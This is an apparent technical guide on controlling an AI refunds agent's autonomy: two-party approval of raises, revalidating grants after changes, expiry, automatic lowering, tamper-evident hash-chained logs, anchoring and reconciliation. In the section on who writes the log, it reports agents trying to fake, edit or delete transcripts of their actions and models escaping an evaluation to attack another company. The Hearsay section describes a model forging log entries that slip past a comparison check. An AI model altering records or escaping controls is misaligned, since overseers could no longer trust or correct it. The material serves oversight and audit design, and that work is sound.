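| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier moves the agent to a new model | Test the agent again; continue only if the grant allows for this kind of change |
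| Tools or credentials | The agent gets a store-credit tool | Work out again what the agent can do; reduce its permissions or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper to answer emails | Limit the helper to its subtask |
| Phase of the task | The agent goes from drafting a refund offer to sending it | Give each phase its own permissions, with a check between them |
| Outside material that becomes guidance | The agent saves a customer's claim about the returns policy as a rule | Record where the rule came from; review actions with serious effects |
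| Safeguards | Somebody turns off the reviewer's queue | Block actions until someone restores it by a route the agent cannot use |

The enforcement point should check whether the grant is still valid after a change to the agent, separately from whether an action is within the grant's limits. After an unapproved change of model, it should refuse even a $5 refund, because the two approvers judged a different agent.

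The company has to decide how sensitive this check should be. Tying the grant to a digest of the agent's entire setup would detect every change, but even a corrected spelling mistake would suspend the grant. Tying it only to the list of tools would cause few interruptions but would miss a change of model. Zhang and Zhang propose a list of acceptable changes, which falls between these options, but they acknowledge that acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one, as when a new software component and a later settings change together open a route to the network. They call this compositional drift and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open.

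All of this depends on the change being reported to the enforcement point. A supplier can replace a model on its own servers without telling customers, so the contract should require notice, and the company should still run its own tests.

### Version numbers for approved actions

Lowering an agent's level does not automatically cancel actions the agent has already started. Suppose the company sends refunds to its payment provider in a batch at 18:00. At 16:50 the enforcement point passes a $180 refund under Level 3 and queues it. At 17:10 the team lead finds a fault and lowers the agent to Level 2. Unless something checks the queue, the refund will still go out at 18:00.

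Shajari's November 2026 paper deals with this by numbering each state of an agent's authority. The number goes up by one whenever the agent's authority increases or decreases, and each approved action carries the number that was current when it was approved. If the refund carries number 8 and the team lead's change has moved the agent to number 9, the enforcement point rejects the refund at 18:00. The refund can still go ahead if it passes a complete new check, which at Level 2 means a reviewer approves it.

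Shajari built a prototype around a simulated trading agent. In one test, the system approved an action under number 1 and then reduced the agent's authority, which changed the number to 2. The prototype rejected the old action before it reached the simulated broker. In another test, an irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme left the number the same, so the approved action went through. Comparing the numbers took about 0.08 microseconds, which is too little to justify skipping the check, though a real system would also have to fetch the current number.

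These tests ran on one computer, without a queue or an outside provider. In practice, a check when the refund enters the queue is too early, while a check immediately before the company sends the refund leaves only a brief gap. Closing that gap completely would require the provider to compare the numbers itself. Once the provider has irrevocably accepted a payment, no later change of level can stop it. If the enforcement point cannot confirm the current number, for example because of a network fault, Shajari's design has it refuse the action or seek a fresh authorisation.

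A version number also reflects only the changes that a person or system has noticed. If the refund software's new model makes mistakes that go unnoticed, the number stays at 8 and every refund goes through.

### Expiry

An expiry date lowers the level even when nobody has noticed a problem. Request 31 returns the agent to Level 2 at 09:00 on 1 March 2027. The enforcement point checks the date in the signed grant against its own clock, so nobody has to remember to act. Extending the date would let the agent do more, so it counts as a raise and needs two new signatures and recent evidence.

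A grant can also expire after a set number of actions. Zhang and Zhang's formal model limits protected actions instead of days, and they note that an organisation could apply both limits. At forty refunds a day, ninety days is 3,600 refunds. If December is twice as busy, a limit of 3,600 would bring the review forward by about a month. By then the agent would have had more opportunity to do damage than in the same number of normal days, and the team would have more results to examine.

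Permissions the agent does not use can lapse sooner. Zhang and Zhang warn that authority otherwise tends to drift up to the ceiling and stay there, because the evidence that once justified a permission does not go away. Letting a permission lapse would not reduce the worst case if the agent could regain it with the same kind of evidence. Under a two-party rule, the agent cannot regain it alone, so the reduction lasts until two people decide to restore the permission.

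Renewal can easily become a habit, so the company should stagger the dates and give low-risk agents longer grants.

### Lowering the level automatically

The system can also lower the level as soon as it detects trouble. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic says the agent goes back to asking a person if the auto mode classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A company that relies on this fallback should test whether it also restores the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.

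Lowering the agent's level needs no approval, but it adds review work. At Level 3 the refunds team checks one refund in five, or eight a day. If the system returned the agent to Level 2 after a single correction, this would happen about once every 25 days, even if the agent stayed as good as in its last test window, with one correction in 200. The team would then spend an extra two hours and forty minutes a day on reviews until two people approved a new request. Request 31 took eight days from filing to start. At that pace, each needless lowering would add about 21 hours of work.

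If the rule instead required two corrections in the same batch of forty checks, the same agent would trip it about once in 290 days. An agent that had gone wrong and needed one refund in ten corrected would usually trip the stricter rule within a day or so and the two-correction rule within two or three days. With the full $5,000 going out each day, the delay would cost perhaps $500 to $1,000. For refunds of this size, waiting for the second correction is the better choice, and it also spares the approvers frequent requests to restore the level.

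An agent that can do lasting harm with a single action, such as deleting a live system or publishing customers' addresses, should lose access to that action at the first credible sign of trouble, even if most alarms turn out to be false. Shajari similarly suggests that one severe event may justify immediate action, while minor anomalies may need to persist before they do. The response can also be partial. After one correction, the system might lower the refund limit to $100 and double the number of checks, so customers with small claims notice nothing.

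If a refund above $200 goes out without approval, either the enforcement point has failed or the agent has found a way round it. Lowering the agent's level is not enough, because the lower level depends on the same enforcement point. The supervisor therefore needs a separate way to stop the agent, such as cancelling the payment key with the provider.

Restoring an agent's autonomy level after it has been lowered counts as raising it. In one of Shajari's tests, the system cut a trading agent's limit from $10,000 an order to $1,000 and took away live trading when market conditions moved outside those the agent had been tested in. When conditions returned to normal, the system restored both automatically. Automatic restoration is convenient, and it is reasonable if the cause was external and has clearly ended. Under a two-party rule, however, it is an unauthorised escalation unless the approvers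 agreed to it in advance.

The grant for the refunds agent could therefore allow an automatic return to Level 3 once the order records have been available for an hour after an outage. If the level fell because the agent made mistakes, the team lead and the head should have to sign again. The enforcement point can verify that an outage has ended, but a few good days after a run of mistakes are weak evidence that anyone has fixed the cause.

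## Writing the change to a tamper-evident log

By March 2027 the refunds agent may have moved up to Level 3, dropped back after two corrections and returned to Level 3 with two new signatures. If an auditor then asks who allowed it to send a $190 refund without review on 14 January, the company has to know which grant was in force that day and who approved it. The accountability log records both, but the auditor has reason to believe it only if the company can show that nobody has changed the entries since they were written.

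### What an entry contains

An entry has to make sense to someone who reads it years later, when the company may have redefined Level 3 or replaced its approval system. It therefore gives the settings themselves as well as the level's name. The entry for request 31 might look like this, again with invented details and shortened strings:

| Field | Entry 58 |
|---|---|
| Event | Raise approved |
| Written | 24 November 2026, 10:05, by the approval system |
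| Agent | Refunds agent; model release 8, instructions version 14, tool list version 6, enforcement rules version 5 |
| Old settings | Level 2: no refunds without approval; grant digest 2b70…c5e8 |
| New settings | Level 3: refunds without approval up to $200 each and $5,000 a day; grant digest a1d9…3f46 |
| Request | Number 31, digest 7c1e…a904 |
| Supervisor's approval | Staff number 0518, 23 November, 14:32, signature 3045…b21f |
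| Deployer's approval | Staff number 0107, 24 November, 10:05, signature 3046…09ce |
| Evidence | Results for 800 refunds, 2 to 21 November; file digest e5d0…731c |
| Reason | Customers with small claims get their money the same day |
| Start and expiry | 1 December 2026, 09:00, to 1 March 2027, 09:00 |
| Previous entry's hash | 91fa…60bd |
| This entry's hash | c83e…17d2 |
| Log's signature | 5f12…e07a |

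The line for the agent covers more than the model because an operator may later have to show that it ran the agent it documented. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), this requires records identifying the model, the tool definitions and the controls around them, such as the approval gate. The evidence file contains details of customers' orders, so the log keeps only its digest. Anyone who later produces the file can use the digest to prove that it is the one named in the entry.

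The company should log refused requests in the same form. Otherwise a reader would see that request 31 succeeded but not that the approvers had refused an earlier one. A refusal has the refuser's signature and leaves the settings unchanged. An automatic lowering has no signatures, so its entry lists the rule and the corrections that triggered it. An emergency raise has one signature and is labelled as an emergency. Nobody edits an old entry, even to fix a typo. They correct it in a new entry.

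Entry 58 records an approval, and the agent's level changes a week later. When the enforcement point loads the grant on 1 December, it should write its own entry containing the grant's digest. If that digest differs from the one in entry 58, the agent is running under settings that the approvers did not sign.

The system should also write the entry before the raise takes effect. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, offers a model. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a log that returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate, and browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks one. The enforcement point can likewise refuse a raise that arrives without a signed receipt from the log. If the log is unavailable, raises wait, but lowerings take effect at once and the system records them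 afterwards.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a digest like the one that identifies request 31. Each entry in a hash chain includes the previous entry's hash, so its own hash depends on every earlier entry.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash to show how the chain behaves. The toy hash multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the refund limit in dollars and the entry's number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 000 as its previous hash.

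| Entry | Event | Limit without approval | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier request refused | $0 | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | Request 31 approved | $200 | 001 | 209 |
| 3 | Limit lowered after a correction | $100 | 209 | 566 |

For entry 2, for example, the sum is 7 × 1 + 200 + 2 = 209. Now suppose somebody wants the log to show that the approved limit was $500:

1. They change only the limit. Recomputing entry 2 gives 509, but the entry still contains 209, so the check on its hash fails.
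2. They replace 209 with 509 as entry 2's hash. Entry 3 still gives 209 as the previous hash, so the link between the two entries fails.
3. They correct that link as well. Recomputing entry 3 now gives 666, but the entry contains 566, so the check on its hash fails.
4. They replace 566 with 666. Every check passes.

The chain therefore reveals tampering by someone who can alter one entry but not the ones after it. An insider who controls the whole log can rebuild it from the altered entry onwards, and a computer could do this for thousands of entries in seconds. Only a person who had kept a copy of 566 would notice the change.

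The toy hash also gives 209 for a limit of $1,200, so somebody could change the limit to that amount without disturbing anything else. SHA-256 is suitable for real logs because nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

### Signatures and changing keys

Making a digital signature requires a private key, but checking it requires only the public key. Both approvers signed the digest of request 31, so an insider who rebuilds the log cannot change $200 to $500 without contradicting the signed request. The insider could still remove the raise, drop an embarrassing refusal or change the reason given for a lowering, because the approvers' signatures don't cover those changes.

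The log's own signature on each entry covers these cases, except when the person responsible can use the log's key, as the administrator who runs the log often can.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a hash chain with a key that changes after every entry. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a tag, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4 and cannot make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one and check all the tags.

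This works well against an outsider who breaks in after logging has started, but much less well against an administrator who has run the machine from the beginning and could have copied the first key.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses that harder case, assuming that the log's operator can never be trusted. The operator must keep proving to outside auditors that old events are still in the log and that each new version agrees with earlier ones. The paper's prototype could prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million using 3 kilobytes of data, where a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

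The log uses a version of the Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers every entry. Laurie and colleagues work through a log of seven entries. To prove that the log contains the fourth entry, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the third entry, one covering the first two entries and one covering the last three. The auditor hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with last month's log unchanged. Certificate Transparency uses essentially Crosby and Wallach's tree, and its designers credit them.

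A company that changes agents' autonomy levels twenty times a year doesn't need the short proofs a Merkle tree provides, since an auditor can read the whole log in an afternoon. The tree is still useful if the company wants to show one entry to a customer or a court without revealing the rest.

A Merkle tree also does not stop an insider from rebuilding the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that records agents' actions in such a tree, with proofs of 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, change the stored data and build a new tree, and names outside anchoring as part of the remedy.

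### Anchors

An anchor is a copy of the log's latest hash, or of its root, held by another party so that the insider can neither change it nor have it changed. Suppose the refunds company emails the latest hash to its outside accountant after every level change. In the toy log, the accountant would hold 566, which would not match the 666 at the end of the rebuilt log. To avoid detection, the insider would have to invent a different history that ends in the same hash, which is computationally infeasible with SHA-256.

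An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the accountant received a hash once a month, an insider could alter new entries for up to a month without contradicting any anchor. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an anchor shows a record existed no later than the moment of anchoring, but not exactly when the event took place or whether the record is true.

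| Tampering | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Editing an entry | Its recomputed hash no longer matches, or the next entry's link breaks |
| Deleting an entry from the middle | The next entry's link matches nothing, and a number is missing |
| Reordering entries | The links between them break |
| Cutting off the latest entries | An anchor or an outside copy made after those entries |
| Rewriting the whole log | An anchor made before the rewrite |
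| Showing different versions to different readers | The readers compare their latest hashes with each other or with one shared anchor |

The checks in the first three rows work only if the person tampering leaves the rest of the log unchanged. Rebuilding the later entries as well amounts to rewriting the log, which only an anchor reveals.

Deleting the latest entries is the easiest kind of tampering, because the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. If the team lead switched the agent to Level 3 on Friday and a friendly administrator deleted that last entry on Monday, the log would look as it did on Thursday. An anchor sent on Friday after the change would reveal the deletion. The company can also send an anchor every day, even when nothing has changed, so that a missing anchor is a warning.

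Somebody has to make the comparison because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering can't be detected in a log that nobody examines. The accountant could ask for a copy of the log each quarter, recompute the chain with independent software and look for every hash received since the last check.

### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

The most detailed published test of these layers for AI agents is *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026). Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a recorder that logs each action an agent takes, including the policy check and any human approval. They ran it on one computer with simulated workloads of up to 10,000 events, and repeated the timing runs thirty times. They started with plain text logging and added one layer at a time: a structured format, a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and an anchor on a public blockchain.

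With every layer switched on, recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the additional layers added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder then prepared an anchor. The pattern also held for real records from a coding agent, though these contained only 38 events.

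To estimate the cost of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network, measured the computation each one needed and applied assumed fees. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events, with an anchor after every 100, would cost $2.30 (about a quarter of a cent per anchor) on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 (about $6.89 per anchor) on Ethereum itself.

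Those batches of 100 are useful for a log of everything an agent does, but level changes are rare enough to anchor one at a time. Twenty a year would cost about five cents on the cheaper network and $138 on Ethereum, so there is no good reason for a raise to wait for the next batch. Brömme also says that privilege changes and human approvals may need immediate anchoring, while routine messages can wait.

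For the detection tests, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | All layers, with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to contradict it. There were no false alarms.

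The last row is the most relevant to a dishonest insider. In the other tests, the simulated attacker did not rebuild the later hashes. If it had, the chain would have detected nothing. In the last row, the conflicting versions were each internally consistent, as a carefully rebuilt log would be, and only the anchor distinguished them. The researchers caution that detecting removal of the latest entries after a break-in still requires a copy on another machine. They also did not test other kinds of anchor, so the results support anchoring in general but give no reason to prefer a blockchain.

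### Where to keep the anchor

An anchor is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the entries, so the company can keep it almost anywhere. The options differ mainly in whom the company and anyone who later doubts it have to trust.

| Anchor | Cost | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Ordinary storage fees | The storage provider and whoever can close the account |
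| Timestamping authority | Low cost per stamp | The authority's key and clock, and somebody outside the log team to keep the stamps |
| Transparency log | Low, plus some set-up | The log's operator, or the witnesses who check it |
| Counterparty | An email per change | The other party, to keep the hash and not collude |
| Public blockchain | From under a cent to about $7 an anchor at the assumed fees, plus managing an account | The network, to keep running and preserve old records |

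Write-once storage prevents deletion as well as revealing it. Schneier and Kelsey mention an early version, a printer that Cliff Stoll attached to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record. The modern equivalent needs careful settings. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, not even the account's most powerful user can delete a file or shorten its lock in "compliance mode", but closing the account deletes everything. In "governance mode", people with a special permission can override the lock, and the AWS web console requests the override by default. In either mode, someone can still place a newer version on top of a locked file, so a checker has to request the original version. The account should belong to somebody other than the log's administrator, such as the auditor.

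A timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. Racioppi plans to use such stamps in *Mandato*, and notes that under EU rules a "qualified" timestamp carries a legal presumption of integrity. Timestamps are a strong defence against backdating, because an insider who rebuilt November's log in January could obtain only January stamps. They are weaker against deletion, since an insider can delete the stamps along with the entries if the company holds the only copies.

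A transparency log publishes what it receives, so the insider cannot quietly discard it. Sigstore runs one called Rekor for software signatures, and a company could submit its signed hashes to a similar log. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced the general release of a version that is cheaper to run. A dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, a risk that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge for Certificate Transparency. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes a remedy called witnessing, in which other parties check that entries have only been added, not changed or removed.

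The cheapest way to anchor the log is to have a counterparty record its latest hash. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines record each other's latest hashes, so that anyone who wants to rewrite one log has to corrupt several. If an outside contact centre supervises the refunds agent, the centre and the company can email each other their latest hashes every day. Their different interests make collusion less likely, though both might want to erase the record of a raise in the agent's autonomy that lost a customer's money.

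Public blockchains suit two organisations that have no trusted third party in common. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour blockchains for disputes between such organisations, but say that write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. They add that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. For the refunds company, locked storage in the auditor's account and an email to the accountant would cost almost nothing, and an insider would have to defeat both.

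### Who writes the log and who holds the keys

The agent should not be able to write to the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple text log that malicious tools can overwrite. Agents have also tried to alter such records themselves. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their actions. A security centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

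*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a safer design, in which a gateway on a separate machine checks agents' actions and writes every decision to a hash-chained log. The agent holds no credentials for that machine. A checking tool recomputes the chain and reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing number, a broken link or an altered entry. For the refunds company, the approval system and the enforcement point would be able to add entries to a separate log service but not change or delete any.

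Different administrators should also run the approval system, the log and the account that stores the anchors. If one person runs all three, the company is relying on that person's honesty. Approvers keep their private keys on their own devices. The log's signing key belongs in a hardware module that never releases it, though an administrator may still be able to make the module sign something false.

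The company should avoid shared secret keys for approvals. Kodathala's gateway authenticates users' messages with a secret that both the user and the gateway hold. This is fast, but the secret used to check a message can also be used to create one, so an outsider can't tell whether the user or the gateway created it. The approvers' passkeys don't have this problem.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a logged approval as evidence only on the assumption that the approver's key was valid and the recording system was working. The company should therefore log every new, replaced or cancelled key, and keep the old public keys so that people can still check old signatures.

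Some signatures may become forgeable while the company still needs them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. A company starting a log now should use one of those standards for the log's signature. If the approvers' passkeys don't yet support them, prompt anchoring helps. An anchor from November 2026, for example, shows that the two signatures already existed then, so they weren't forged with a method developed later. Anchoring only works while the hash remains sound. Brömme uses the longer SHA-512 for records that must last, but notes that NIST still approves SHA-256.

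### Keeping entries and erasing personal data

Legal retention periods vary, but the company has reason to keep the entries indefinitely, because each hash depends on the earlier ones and twenty short entries a year take up almost no space. But the supporting evidence, including test results and approval screens, may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the company may have to delete.

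If the chain covered that material directly, deleting it would break the chain. Kodathala's gateway avoids this by storing the content in encrypted form beside each entry and including only its digest in the entry's hash. To erase the content, the gateway clears the encrypted part, marks the original entry as redacted without deleting it, and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and a reader can still see what the gateway decided.

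A digest can reveal short or predictable content. Anyone with the digest of a four-digit staff number could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match in a moment. To prevent this, the company should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and erase that value when it erases the content.

The other gap is that erased records can survive in backups. Kodathala's gateway encrypts all its stored content under one master key, so an old backup of an erased record stays readable to anyone who holds that key. The Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so destroying one key would erase every copy of that event. But it derives these keys from a batch key, and anyone who keeps the batch key can recreate them, so the company also has to destroy the batch key and re-encrypt the remaining events. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that whether destroying keys satisfies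 privacy law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

Personal data should also stay out of write-once storage. If a lock prevents an insider from deleting a file before 2033, the company can't delete it at a customer's request either. The locked account should hold hashes and perhaps the bare entries, with the evidence kept elsewhere. The company has to keep the approvers' staff numbers for as long as it may have to answer for raising the agent's autonomy level.

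The company needs backups of the evidence it keeps. If it loses the only copy of the test results for request 31, the digest in entry 58 proves that a file existed but not what it contained.

### Entries written after a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey accepted that no method can protect entries written after an attacker gains control of the machine that writes them. The attacker can then make the machine record anything, including a correctly linked entry that gives a false reason for lowering the agent's autonomy level. The company will anchor that entry just as it would a true one.

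Suppose an intruder takes over the log service at 02:00 on 10 December and the company finds out on 14 December. If the company sent an anchor at 18:00 on 9 December, it can still verify everything logged up to then. It must treat later entries as unproven, even if every hash matches. The approvers' signatures remain useful, because the intruder cannot invent a raise with two valid signatures unless they also controlled the approvers' devices or the list of keys. Lowerings, refusals and automatic changes have no such protection, so the company must check them against records the intruder could not reach, such as the payment provider's.

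## Testing whether any raise went unrecorded

Suppose an IT administrator uses the cloud provider's console to give the refunds agent direct access to the payment key, so that it can pay customers without going through the enforcement point. Nobody records the change in the accountability log. Every hash in the log still matches, the signatures are genuine, and the accountant's anchors agree with the company's copy. The log has integrity because nobody has altered its entries, but it is incomplete because this raise is missing.

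Entries can also go missing without any misconduct. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead and writes each decision to a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that the system had already sent out were missing from the record. The chain still passed every check because the lost entries were the newest. When the database saved entries before confirming them, the system lost no decisions in 70 runs covering thirteen kinds of fault.

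The enforcement point should therefore accept a receipt from the log only if the log has saved the entry to disk. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test the case of a dishonest administrator. A better receipt would not have helped on 17 March, because nobody asked for one.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor can't check a claim like "we always get both signatures" until the company says what it covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, lists what a checkable claim needs: a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The company has to settle all of these before anyone reaches a verdict, because otherwise it could narrow the claim after finding an awkward case.

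Suppose the company claims that in March no refunds agent was raised without both authorisations.

| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | Two-party rule, version 4: the deployer and the supervisor both sign the same request before a raise takes effect |
| Scope | Any raise from 1 to 31 March 2027, for every agent that can cause a refund, including helpers and test copies |
| Records and writers | Level changes (log service); signed requests and grants (approval system); accounts and keys (identity system); roles and permissions (cloud provider); refunds paid (payment provider) |
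| Decision rule | One raise without both signatures contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every raise and that each had both |

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one raise broke the policy. A missing signature counts as a breach only if the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the signature may have been lost. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every raise and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

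Companies often report "no exceptions found" for a month. That statement is true if every raise was authorised, but also if the auditor had no record that could have revealed an exception.

### Why signatures and anchors cannot prove completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories with identical records. In the refunds company's case, the log shows two raises, on 8 and 24 March, each signed by both approvers. In one history, those were the only raises, so the claim is true. In the other, somebody also raised the agent's autonomy level on 17 March without authorisation and the log omitted it, so the claim is false.

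Two histories can produce the same log entries, hashes, signatures and anchors even though one includes an unrecorded raise. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every raise was recorded. "Supported" would be wrong if there was an unrecorded raise, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there was not, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

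The same argument applies to any month in which the claim is true. If there had also been one unauthorised raise that the log omitted, nothing the auditor reads would be different. An anchor wouldn't reveal the omission, because it covers only the entries that the log's operator submitted, and the operator never submitted this one.

The proof assumes that the people under audit may leave out events but never invent them, and that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them. Real people and systems are less reliable, but the conclusion still holds, because allowing for forged entries or faulty outside records only adds more histories that the auditor can't tell apart. It does weaken findings of contradiction, which depend on the outside records being right.

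From this model, Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim:

- **Coverage.** Independent evidence must rule out an unrecorded action that broke the policy.
- **Authorisation.** Independent records must show that the required people approved the action, including details such as the amount.
- **Completeness.** The auditor must test completeness separately from integrity, because intact entries are no evidence that others aren't missing.

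The two-party procedure handles authorisation well, because both approvers sign the exact limits and the agent cannot sign for them. Showing that every raise was recorded is much harder, because that depends on systems the approvers may never see.

How independent those systems are depends on who is checking. If the head wants to check the refunds team, the identity system is independent as long as another department runs it. If a customer wants to check the whole company, only the cloud provider and the payment provider are outside the company's control.

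The proof is short, and its conclusion gives a buyer whose supplier advertises tamper-proof logs a reason to ask for a record that the supplier does not write. The conclusion may seem obvious, since no log can list what nobody wrote in it. Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee support. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with invented records of a document agent's emails and have not tested it on a real agent.

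### The experiment with 28 falsified records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the software that keeps a record also falsifies it. They used aider, an open-source coding agent, and added a hash chain to the record it keeps of its own work. In 14 runs, they altered aider so that it never wrote down the model's first reply. In another 14, they made it add a closing paragraph that the model had not produced, which said that every test had passed. A ledger outside aider recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed.

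The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Comparing aider's record with the ledger revealed all 28 falsehoods. The record lacked 14 replies that were in the ledger and contained 14 invented paragraphs that were not. The comparison flagged none of the 28 unaltered aider records.

The hash chain was bound to fail this test, because aider computed the hashes from whatever it had written. The test was also easy for the ledger, since the researchers knew what was false and used a single program. But the ledger did nearly as well on harder tests. With the matching rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations to records from runs with another company's model and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of its 28 runs with that model, SWE-agent, another coding agent, had left out tool calls that the model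 made.

On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the comparison flagged 37. After the researchers added exemptions for text that the software legitimately writes itself, it flagged only one. A company comparing its own records should expect many harmless mismatches at first, and should be careful about exempting them, since an exemption can also hide a real raise.

The researchers also gave a model the matching rules and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The model succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version let each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record, and after a small repair it stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. One signed request should likewise account for only one raise, so that nobody can reuse December's approval to explain a change in March.

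Dai and colleagues assume that the agent's software cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route, and that whoever runs the ledger is honest. They tested five coding agents on tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and none of the falsified entries concerned permissions. A ledger like theirs could have missed the change of 17 March, because the administrator made it in the cloud console rather than through the agent. The refunds company needs outside records from the places where people and programs can change permissions.

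### Reconciling the log with other systems

Reconciliation means comparing the log with records that other systems write, to find changes that appear in only one of them. It has six steps, and someone who neither approves raises nor runs the log should carry them out.

1. List every agent that can cause a refund, using the identity system, the cloud provider and the payment provider's list of keys. The log is no use for this, because an agent that nobody registered has no entries in it.
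2. Rebuild each agent's expected level. Start with the settings confirmed at the last reconciliation and apply each log entry in order.
3. Read the permissions actually in force from the enforcement point, the identity system and the providers, and compare them with the expected level. The dashboard may show only the level's name.
4. Take each change in the log and look for the matching change in the other systems.
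5. Take each change in the other systems that affects an agent's freedom and look for the matching log entry.
6. Compare the refunds actually paid with the level that applied when each one went out.

The log shows the refunds agent at Level 2 from 09:00 on 1 March, when the grant from request 31 expired. A new grant raised it to Level 3 on 8 March. It returned to Level 2 on 19 March after two corrections, and the approvers restored Level 3 on 24 March. If the payment provider's records show an unreviewed refund of $190 on 4 March, that refund conflicts with the logged level, even if the agent's permissions look correct today.

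The cloud provider's record is valuable because the company's own administrators can't edit it. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, each account has a read-only event history covering the past 90 days of management events, which include changes to permissions. Reconfiguring the longer-term logs that customers set up themselves doesn't affect this history. A monthly reconciliation fits within the 90 days, but an auditor who first looks in December will find nothing from March unless the company kept its own copy.

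To avoid false alarms, the checker should look again the next day at any change with no match, because AWS delivers log files about five minutes after an event on average but does not guarantee this. False alarms can also arise because AWS services call one another, so one action can produce several events. If the company puts the request number in the description of every permission change, the checker can match records without relying on clocks that may disagree.

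The records also need enough detail to reconstruct each action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from coverage, which is whether the action appears in the record at all. An entry that reads "refund limit updated" has coverage but little fidelity, because the limit could have gone from $200 to $100 or to $2,000.

| Mismatch | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The log has a raise that no other system shows | The change failed, the other record is late or incomplete, or the entry is false |
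| Another system shows a raise that the log lacks | Somebody bypassed the procedure, or the log lost the entry |
| Both show the raise, but with different limits | Somebody made an error or changed the settings after approval |
| The permission changed before the second signature | The raise was unauthorised until both people had signed |
| The log shows a lowering, but the old permission still works | The agent has kept its higher level |
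| Permissions exceed the expected level, with no change on record | The change came by a route that no record covers, or before the records began |
| Permissions match, but a refund exceeded the level | The enforcement point failed, or the agent went round it |

A logged change with no visible effect often has a harmless cause. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests never got an answer but still had a decision on record. In nearly all of them, the database was slow, frozen or cut off, and the system finished only after the requester had stopped waiting. A permission change with no log entry is more suspicious, particularly if it expanded what the agent could do.

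The last step needs more than the enforcement point's own record, because an action that bypasses the enforcement point leaves no entry there. *guardscope* (2026) measures this gap by comparing a control's decisions with records from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the deployed systems it classifies rely on the designs with the narrowest coverage. The refunds company should therefore check the payment provider's list of payments for any that the enforcement point never allowed.

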